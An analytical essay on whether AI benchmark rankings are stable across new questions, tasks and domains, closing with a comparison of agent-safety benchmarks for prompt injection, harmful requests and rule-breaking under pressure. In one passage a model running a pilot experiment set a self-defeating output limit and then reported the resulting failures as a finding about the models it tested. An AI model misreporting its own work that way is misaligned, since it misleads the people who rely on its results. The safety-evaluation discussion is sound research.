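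One way to detect this is to write new items that match the old ones as closely as possible and compare how far each model's score falls. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school math problems published in 2021. They paid people to write problems without help from AI. They showed each writer three of the original problems and specified how many steps the new one should take to solve. They then discarded problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

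GSM1k, the new copy of GSM8k, closely matched the original. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Other models lost up to 8 points, while some lost nothing. Among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8k, about 8% of pairs swapped places, and Kendall's tau was 0.83. The same seven models led both lists, with GPT-4o first on each. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained specifically for math, fell furthest in rank, from 12th place to 20th, as its score dropped from 82.6% to 75.4%. That drop was more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Math-Shepherd was involved in 8 of the 31 swaps. All but two of the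 other 23 were between models less than 3 points apart on GSM8k, a gap that chance could produce.

Memorized test questions don't fully explain the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd's score dropped even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system that graded Math-Shepherd's work in training passed on information about the right reasoning steps. Another group of models had a few GSM8k problems in its training data, but its scores hardly dropped.

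A simpler approach is to change only the numbers in the old problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this raised the rate of logical errors by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, but lowered it by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Differences of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but not of two as far apart as GPT-4o and Gemma 2 2B.

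### Tests that renew their questions

Some groups keep replacing a test's questions so that models have less chance to train on them. *LiveBench* does this for a range of subjects, and SWE-rebench does it for programming, with tasks taken from recent changes to open-source software. Scores from different editions of a test are not comparable. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench* (2026), a table of scores and prices, listed o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, ahead of GPT-5.5 by 84.6% to 80.7%. The table had apparently combined results from different sets of questions.

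A fair comparison runs the same models on older and newer tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models five times each on tasks from January 2025 and again on tasks from March and April. They counted a model's thinking and non-thinking modes as separate models, and gave every model the same agent software and prompts. Only three of the 78 pairs swapped places, and tau was 0.88. The table shows those three pairs, with the standard error of each lead in brackets.

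| Pair | First model's lead, January | First model's lead, March–April |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) and DeepSeek-V3 (December version) | +2.6 (1.7) | −0.6 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-235B thinking and Qwen3-32B non-thinking | +0.5 (2.2) | −1.5 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-32B thinking and Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 (1.3) | −1.0 (1.8) |

None of these is an established reversal, since no model has a clear lead in the second period. The standard errors also cover only variation between runs, and the choice of tasks adds more variation. GPT-4.1 fell the most, from 31.1% to 26.7%, but stayed first because it started more than 9 points ahead.

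Badertdinov and colleagues also compared seven models' scores on the March and April tasks with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older public test of the same kind. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on the old test and only 21.3% on the new tasks, but just two of the 21 pairs of models changed order. One was the pair of DeepSeek models, where a 4.5-point lead on the old test became a 0.6-point deficit on the new tasks. SWE-rebench's tasks come from many more projects than the older test's, and software rather than people checked their quality, so the drops in score don't measure contamination.

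The order looks less stable in early 2026. AI-Radar, a news site, and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* give January scores for nine models that also appear on the February leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 came first and second among the nine in both months, but seven of the 36 pairs of models switched order, and tau was 0.61. Kimi K2 Thinking went from 5.9 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 to 1.1 points behind.

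But the samples were small, with 48 tasks in January and 57 in February. If the difference between two models' success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, their gap over 48 tasks has a standard error of 4.3 points, so even the 5.9-point lead could be luck. SWE-rebench also changed its method between the two months. It removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped a limit of 80 steps and told models the names of some functions that the tests would call. Any of these changes could have helped one model more than another. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes the next update, which combined March, April and part of May into a batch of 110 tasks.

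Fixed and renewed tests have also ranked two versions of Claude in opposite orders. In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench ran current models on their fixed set of tasks, using the same agent for every model. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 51.7% to 43.8%. Contamination could explain the reversal, but so could the difference in agents between the two benchmarks. The 7.9-point lead is also less than two standard errors, on the same assumption as before.

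### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 tasks. In each, a model reads a report of a problem in an open-source Python project and changes the code to fix it. The solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counted 133 entries from 59 distinct approaches by September 2025. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it, and advised other developers to do the same.

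OpenAI's two reasons were that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not ask for. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

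Some models' training data did include information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew on information about a later version of the software that included the setting. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the previous six months. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of original fixes or problem descriptions.

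This is good evidence against using the scores to measure progress, but weaker evidence that the ranking was wrong. If the leading models had memorized the same share of answers, their order would have stayed the same, and OpenAI did not estimate how much each model gained from memorization. But a small difference would have been enough to change the order. A model that remembered five more fixes than a rival would gain a full point on it, about as much as luck may have added to the winner's score on this leaderboard.

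Faulty tests had already changed the order. *UTBoost* (2025) added missing tests and corrected the software that reads their results, which exposed 169 solutions that had wrongly passed. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of its tasks contained errors. Epoch also upgraded its agent software and raised its limits on model output in February 2026, which improved scores significantly. Comparing one model's score from before the upgrade with another's from after it would therefore compare the software as well as the models.

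A new test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### When the requests change

In the earlier example with easy and hard items, model A led when 80% of requests were easy and model B led when half were. If users start to trust a chatbot with harder work, B can become the better choice even though neither model has changed.

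Leaderboards based on live votes reflect such changes, and their operators may introduce others. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) began counting image comparisons from its Agent Mode in its main image ranking, according to an October 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If Agent Mode users want different kinds of pictures, that alone could change the models' order. Readers can check this by viewing the agent comparisons separately on Arena.

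Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing conditions more directly in *TabReD*, a study of prediction from tables of data. They collected eight datasets, mostly from business, on matters such as loan defaults and delivery times, and divided each into training and test cases in two ways. A random split takes test cases from the whole period, so a model trains on other cases from the same weeks. A date-based split trains on older cases and tests on newer ones, as in real use. They made three splits of each kind and trained four methods 15 times on every split.

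Splitting the data by date instead of at random changed both the order of the methods and the gaps between them. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a smaller advantage over neural networks on the date-based splits of six datasets. TabR, which looks up similar past cases, beat a simple neural network at predicting cooking times and insurance sales on random splits but not on date-based ones. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may benefit from information that leaks between cases of the same date, and that looking up old cases helps less once conditions have changed.

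Choosing the wrong model could make little difference. In the study's main date-based results for insurance, the simple network scored 0.9500 and TabR scored 0.9487, where 1 is perfect. The study also compares methods that the researchers retrained for each split, not finished products. Still, few researchers could have noticed the problem using the datasets they had. Of 100 common datasets, 53 might have contained changes over time, but only 15 recorded the dates needed to check.

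### A different model under the same name

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When they asked the models whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from about 50% to 76%. GPT-3.5 had overtaken GPT-4 on that task in three months, though this is only weak evidence of how the two compared on other tasks.

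The GSM1k results contain a similar case, which also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the April and May 2024 previews of Gemini 1.5 Pro. With their standard prompt, the previews came fifth and sixth on GSM8k, 0.2 points apart. With another prompt, the April preview came third with 90.8% and the May preview came 19th with 80.2%. The scorer read the last number in each response as the answer, so the larger gap might come from a change in how the model laid out its answers. A customer whose software read answers the same way would have had the same problem.

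Those previews had dates in their names, so customers could tell them apart. Updates can also improve a model. SWE-rebench reports that a new version of Kimi K2 raised the model's score from 34.6% to 42.3% in August 2025, putting it among the three best open models.

Products built on several models can change even more. The coding tool Junie used Gemini 3 Flash and two older OpenAI models for SWE-rebench's January 2026 tasks. For the February tasks, its main model was Claude Opus 4.6, and it came fourth with 62.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash on its own came 26th with 52.5%. A company that had compared Junie with a rival in January would have needed to repeat the comparison.

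### Frozen models and dated tasks

Most of the evidence suggests that rankings carry over to new questions. About nine in ten pairs of models kept their order on GSM1k and in both of the 2025 SWE-rebench comparisons, and most of the swaps were small enough to be chance. But those studies included models of very different ability, which makes high agreement easier to reach, so the results are less useful to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

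They also cover short periods, because leaderboards drop old models. None of the 13 models in the 2025 SWE-rebench comparison has a score on the February 2026 leaderboard. Android Developers (2026) first released its benchmark of Android programming in March 2026 and had archived Claude Opus 4.6 by June. A company may use a model for much longer than that.

A better study would take perhaps ten models of similar ability, keep them unchanged, and run them repeatedly on batches of tasks from different dates, with the same agent software and scoring throughout. Open models are the easiest to keep unchanged, since anyone can store a copy. Some batches should predate the models' training and others come after it. The study would also need two batches from each period, to measure how often models swap places by chance.

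If extra swaps appeared only between tasks written before the models were trained and tasks written after, contamination would be the likely cause. If they also appeared between batches too new for any model to have seen, the tasks themselves would have changed in a way that suited some models better. Comparing the difficulty and subject of each batch would help show how.

Much of the data needed to test whether rankings last already exists. *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) provides 860 ready-to-run SWE-rebench tasks in monthly batches. These would be enough to detect large changes but not small ones. If two models get different results on 12% of tasks, the gap between them has to change by about 4.7 points between the older and newer halves of the set to exceed two standard errors. Repeated runs would lower that threshold somewhat, but the leading models on the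 February leaderboard were often less than a point apart.

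## Does the order hold across tasks, languages and workplaces?

Two tests of the same skill can rank the same models very differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with short written answers. Qwen1.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, came 50th, one place behind GPT2-335M, a 2019 model about a fortieth of its size. After every model had the same practice on questions of that kind, Qwen1.5-14B came 14th and GPT2-335M came 57th.

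The larger model could probably answer far more of the questions all along, but it was worse at giving the answers in the form the test required.

### Task familiarity

Task familiarity is how well a model's training prepared it for the form and subject of a particular test. Contamination helps a model only on the questions it has already seen, as a leaked exam paper helps a student, while familiarity helps on every test of the same kind, as a preparation course does. Writing fresh questions therefore removes contamination but not familiarity. The new questions in GSM1k match the style of the older math problems so closely that any model with extra practice on such problems would have kept its advantage.

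Differences in familiarity can make tests of the same skill disagree. Zhang and colleagues used two math benchmarks: MathQA, which is multiple choice, and GSM8K, which requires a model to write out its answer. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of models was 0.55, lower than the average of 0.64 between the math tests and four tests of common sense. A buyer choosing a model for math would therefore not have found clearer guidance by looking only at the math benchmarks.

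### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang and colleagues call their method train-before-test. They took 61 open models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they did the following:

1. Rank the models as released.
2. Fine-tune each model, meaning train it a little further, on the benchmark's training examples. Every model gets five passes through the same data.
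3. Repeat this with three different learning rates, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
4. Rank the tuned models on the test questions.

This produced 1,464 tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked about 12% of model pairs in opposite orders on average, down from about 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involved Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, whose agreement with another commonsense test fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

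Sampling error explains little of the original disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, agreement was 0.58 before tuning and 0.77 after. When they used only benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, agreement was 0.51 before tuning and 0.80 after.

The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat more effective. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with tuning. They also dropped one that ranked the released models in the opposite order to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt template. Dropping that one raised the agreement before tuning, so if anything it made the method look less effective.

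Zhang and colleagues also checked whether tuning had created a new order that had little to do with the original models. Before tuning, they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after tuning, so the tuned order reflects something the base models already had. For models trained to follow instructions, which most buyers use, the average was only 0.51. They attribute this to instruction training, which makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

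### One factor behind 24 benchmarks

The scores form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis looks for the one number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the grid as possible:

score on a benchmark ≈ benchmark's average + benchmark's weight × model's number

If this were exact and every weight were positive, all 24 benchmarks would rank the models identically. A single number per model accounted for 70% of the variation among the released models. After tuning, it accounted for 86%, and 93% among the Qwen models alone. The number tends to rise with the amount of computation used in a model's original training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single underlying factor dominates what models can achieve after tuning, and that much of the remaining variation between released models may come from unequal preparation.

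This is good evidence for a general factor among models that differ greatly in size. The largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and those two will rank in the same order on almost any test. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size.

| Models compared | Tau as released | Tau after tuning | Pairs in opposite orders after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 12% |
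| 2 to 3 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.70 | 15% |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 | 29% |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 | 36% |

Model families show the same pattern. The eight Pythia models were trained on equal amounts of text but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models all used similar amounts of training computation, and their agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

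As with shortcuts, differences specific to one test affect the ranking more when models are close in ability. Suppose a model's score is its general ability plus a part specific to that model and test, and that both follow bell curves. These assumptions reproduce the study's overall result if the standard deviation is 10 points for ability and, for the specific part, 6 points before tuning and 2.7 after.

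| Standard deviation of ability, in points | Pairs that two tests order oppositely, as released | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 5 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |

If the specific part reflects real differences and not luck, a buyer who chooses between two equally able models by their scores on another test will lose an average of 3.4 points on their own task compared with the better choice. If they tune the chosen model first, the loss falls to 1.5 points.

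### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the result of tuning can depend on the data used instead. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

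That is a large effect on a score, but Wang and Heckel ran this comparison on only one model, so they could not test whether the choice of collection also changes the order of models.

They instead let each model practice on the test questions without seeing the answers. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the other questions many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Using a different question in the first step changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point.

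To check whether training on the test questions had contaminated the results, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. But rewarding the most common answer changes which answers a model gives, as well as teaching it a format. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, this training will push it toward being right every time. It will also reinforce a wrong answer if that is the most common one. The resulting score is therefore closer to what the model would get by taking a vote among many attempts than to what a customer gets from a single attempt.

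Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After every model had been trained for the test, the gap almost disappeared, and the original beat several of the other versions. Differences in testing may explain part of the change, since the earlier scores came from other papers. Familiarity with the test doesn't explain every gain, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead.

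### Models used as released

These results are useful to a company that plans to tune a model on its own data. Suppose model P now scores 66% on the company's task, because it has had little training on similar tasks, and model Q scores 72%. After tuning, P would score 80% and Q would score 76%. The company should choose P if it will tune the model and Q if it won't. Comparing the models after tuning both correctly identifies P's potential, but a customer who uses P as released still gets 66%.

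Zhang and colleagues narrowed their claim between published versions of the train-before-test paper, and the evidence supports only the narrower one. In an earlier version (2025), they recommended making the method a default part of benchmarking and described it as a tool for "regret-free model selection for downstream applications". In the 2026 version, they refer to "reliable model selection for downstream adaptations" and say that testing models as released is still useful for judging whether those models are ready to deploy.

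Familiarity with a task can be useful. A model that has practiced summarizing contracts a lot will be better at it, and a law firm has no reason to correct for that. Practice is a problem for the firm only if it prepared the model for the test and not for the firm's work, as when a model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions about law but the firm's lawyers want a memo.

A buyer who can't tune a model can put worked examples in the prompt instead. When Zhang and colleagues gave the released models five examples per question, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the gain from tuning. Adding examples works even with commercial models whose providers don't allow tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for that limitation, which may be true but doesn't help anyone choosing among those providers' models.

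### Benchmark order and order at work

The order of the leading models can change with the type of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra led overall by 166 to 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version of the index. A software company that picked the overall leader would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

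Epoch AI also tests models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. People grade the results against the standards they apply to employees, and a model's score is the share of those standards it meets. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%. Epoch tested their successors a month later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index.

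The index did not put either model clearly ahead, so this isn't a reversal. But someone who took the tie to mean the choice didn't matter could have lost 17 points by choosing Astra. The index and the work also involve different skills. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment, while benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

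The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round had as many, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a 17-point lead would be just over two standard errors. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that one model has mastered can hide part of its lead. With that task included, scores of 100% for Fable 5.1 and 65% for Astra would have turned their October tie into a lead of about 3 points for Fable.

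The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, another test of professional work, from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable. Employers' work varies too much for one ranking to suit them all, and an organization that mainly produces research articles and graphics might reasonably give more weight to Epoch's result.

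Astra's weakness in software is harder to attribute to chance, because two organizations found it with different tests and in successive versions of the model. General ability may explain why both Astra and Fable beat older models, but not why each leads the other on some kinds of work.

### Languages and hospitals

The benchmarks in the train-before-test study are almost entirely in English, so its general factor describes performance in English. Models may also be unequally prepared for other languages. Developers differ in how much text in each language they train on, so two models that are equally good in English might perform very differently in Polish.

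Translating an English benchmark only partly tests whether a ranking holds in another language. A question about American tax law, translated into Polish, shows whether a model can reason in Polish, but a Polish customer will ask about Polish taxes. To choose a model for that customer, a buyer needs questions written by Polish speakers. The buyer also needs a separate ranking for each language, because an average over ten languages can favor a model that is mediocre in Polish.

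Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and records. On the tissue samples in Camelyon17, specialized image models' test scores at some hospitals could be a poor guide to their accuracy at another. Wang and Heckel tested language models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Base models did poorly as released but about as well as human doctors after training for the task. A hospital that tested such models only as released could therefore reject one that would do well after some training on its own cases.

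The method needs only one case with a known diagnosis, which makes it practical for a hospital with few labeled records. It could also teach a model to repeat its most common misdiagnosis more consistently, so the hospital would still need a separate set of confirmed diagnoses to check the result. Wang and Heckel did not compare rankings between hospitals, which would require running the same finished models at several sites, with enough cases at each to distinguish real differences from luck.

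### Where a general ranking is enough

One general ability explains most of the order among models that differ widely in size or training. Someone deciding whether to replace a small, old model with a much larger new one can rely on almost any sound benchmark. A company choosing a base model to tune can also rely on a ranking of tuned models, as long as the candidates aren't too similar.

A buyer choosing among a few leading models to use as released needs more than a general ranking. These models are close in ability, so how well each was prepared for the buyer's task may decide which is better. In the train-before-test study, tests disagreed about which model was better in more than a third of pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even after identical tuning. The study included none of today's largest models, so we can't assume that tests would agree more about them. Epoch could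 run a first check by comparing the full order of its six models on its own tasks with their order on the index, though six models form only 15 pairs.

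## Is there one ordering of models by safety?

A company looking for the safest model may want one that refuses to help criminals, ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email, or won't break the rules to meet a target. People disagree about whether the same model is likely to do well on all three.

One view is that safety scores reflect a few common traits, so a developer that trains its models carefully will improve most of the scores together. A combined ranking is then a fair summary of safety, much as a single ranking of general ability is for models of very different sizes. The other view is that calling a model "safest" is meaningful only in relation to a specific harm.

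### Four tests of AI agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four tests of agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out openly harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether they follow an attacker's instructions hidden in material they read during a harmless task, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether they break legal or ethical rules when under pressure to meet a performance target. The table shows how often six of the models behaved unsafely.

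| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, because W depends on the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. With m rankings,

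average correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

With four rankings (m = 4), a W of 0.25 corresponds to an average correlation of 0, and a W of 0.10 corresponds to −0.20. These conversions are only approximate here because there are many ties, with ten of the 11 models scoring 0% on InjecAgent. The published scores, which are rounded, give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. All three values (0.10, 0.15 and 0.19) are below 0.25, the average W for unrelated rankings.

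A study of this size could easily miss a weak agreement. With 11 models and four tests, W has to reach about 0.46, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.28, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Some of the tests were also short. AgentHarm and InjecAgent had 50 cases each and ODCV-Bench about 80, while AgentDojo had 250. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by a single task. Noise from having so few cases pulls correlations toward zero, so the tests may agree somewhat more than the scores suggest.

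Small samples cannot explain the largest differences. Grok did 68 points worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm and 60 points better on AgentDojo, and both gaps are many times their standard errors.

But the AgentDojo scores may be inverted. According to the reported scores, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both tests measure resistance to prompt injection. Li and colleagues explain the 100% scores by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but that doesn't fit the InjecAgent results. They calculated the AgentDojo figures as one minus a "security" score. If a high security score meant that the attack had succeeded, the figures are inverted and these three models were the safest on that test. W, corrected for ties, would then be 0.56 instead of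 0.19, and chance would produce a value that high less than 2% of the time.

There is no direct evidence of such a mistake. The study's main check on these scores was that four of AgentDojo's five sets of tasks rank the models similarly, but they would do so with or without the mistake. Until someone repeats the AgentDojo runs, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence that safety tests disagree in general.

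One reversal that doesn't depend on AgentDojo is between Llama 4 Maverick and Grok. On InjecAgent, Maverick followed injected instructions in 42% of cases and Grok in 2%. On ODCV-Bench, Maverick broke rules in 16% of cases and Grok in 67%. Which of the two is safer depends on whether the buyer worries more about outside attackers or about the agent's own conduct under pressure.

### Eighteen models on three tests

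Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) also found disagreement in a larger comparison, whose main results don't use AgentDojo. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, they ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Higher scores in the table are better, and random guessing would score 0.5 on R-Judge.

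| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

A different model came first on each test. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and 17th of 18 on InjecAgent, while GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. The Spearman correlation between these two tests, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.24, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 18 models.

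A buyer can call one model safer than another if it does at least as well on every test that matters. In 38 of the 153 pairs of models, one model did at least as well as the other on all three tests. Three unrelated rankings would also agree on about 38 pairs, or a quarter of them. So for these models, results on two of the tests are little help in predicting the third. The comparison can still help a buyer choose between some models. Nova-Lite did better than Mistral-Large on all three tests, so no choice of weights could put Mistral-Large ahead.

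Wang and colleagues object to using one score as a substitute for another. They did not expect tests of such different behavior to agree, and they don't conclude that any of the tests is invalid.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between completing fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm and recognizing harmless records on R-Judge. They had nearly reported a trade-off, because the correlation among the first seven models was −0.64, which suggested that cautious models tend to mistake harmless records for harmful ones. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The individual correlations in a study of 12 models call for the same caution, because two unrelated tests will often seem related with so few models.

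Their most reliable finding is about R-Judge's headline score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, so a buyer choosing an inspector by F1 would rank the program above them, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program only 0.5.

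The evidence for common traits is stronger when two tests measure the same behavior. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, which they disguised using three published methods. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with a wide range of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the models by developer. The result still suggests a shared trait, because the two tests have different formats and tasks. But the trait is narrower than safety. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, and neither InjecAgent nor R-Judge was clearly related to StrongREJECT.

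### Weak models that look safe

Llama-3.1-8B may have won on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to carry out harmful tasks. It is one of the least capable models in the comparison. AgentHarm's score counts how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses.

Suppose model X attempts 80% of harmful tasks and gets 20% of the way through each one on average. It completes 16% of the harmful work, so its safety score is 100 − 16 = 84. Model Y attempts 30% and gets 70% of the way, so it completes 21% and scores 79. X ranks as safer although it refuses far less often. If better tools let X get 70% of the way on average, it will complete 56% of the harmful work and its score will fall to 44.

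Ability can also raise a safety score. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, showed that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in general ability. R-Judge has this problem because its F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the general knowledge exam. A model could therefore move up the ranking just by getting better at tests. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognizes as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

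Weakness doesn't explain most of the AgentHarm ranking, because the least capable models don't rank as the safest. Mixtral-8x22B and Claude-3-Haiku have almost the same score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but Mixtral scored 0.24 on AgentHarm and Haiku 0.81. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two tests' published scores is only about 0.1. AgentHarm's agreement with StrongREJECT also suggests that it partly measures willingness, since answering a forbidden question probably takes less skill than completing a task in several steps. Weakness may still explain an individual result such as Llama-3.1-8B's. An evaluator would have to report refusals and failed attempts separately to find out.

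Other evidence suggests that a model's ability is a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that ability test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. He credits the improvement in some models to engineering effort. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge differed in safety by developer. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on a test of blackmail and leaking, and more than half on StrongREJECT.

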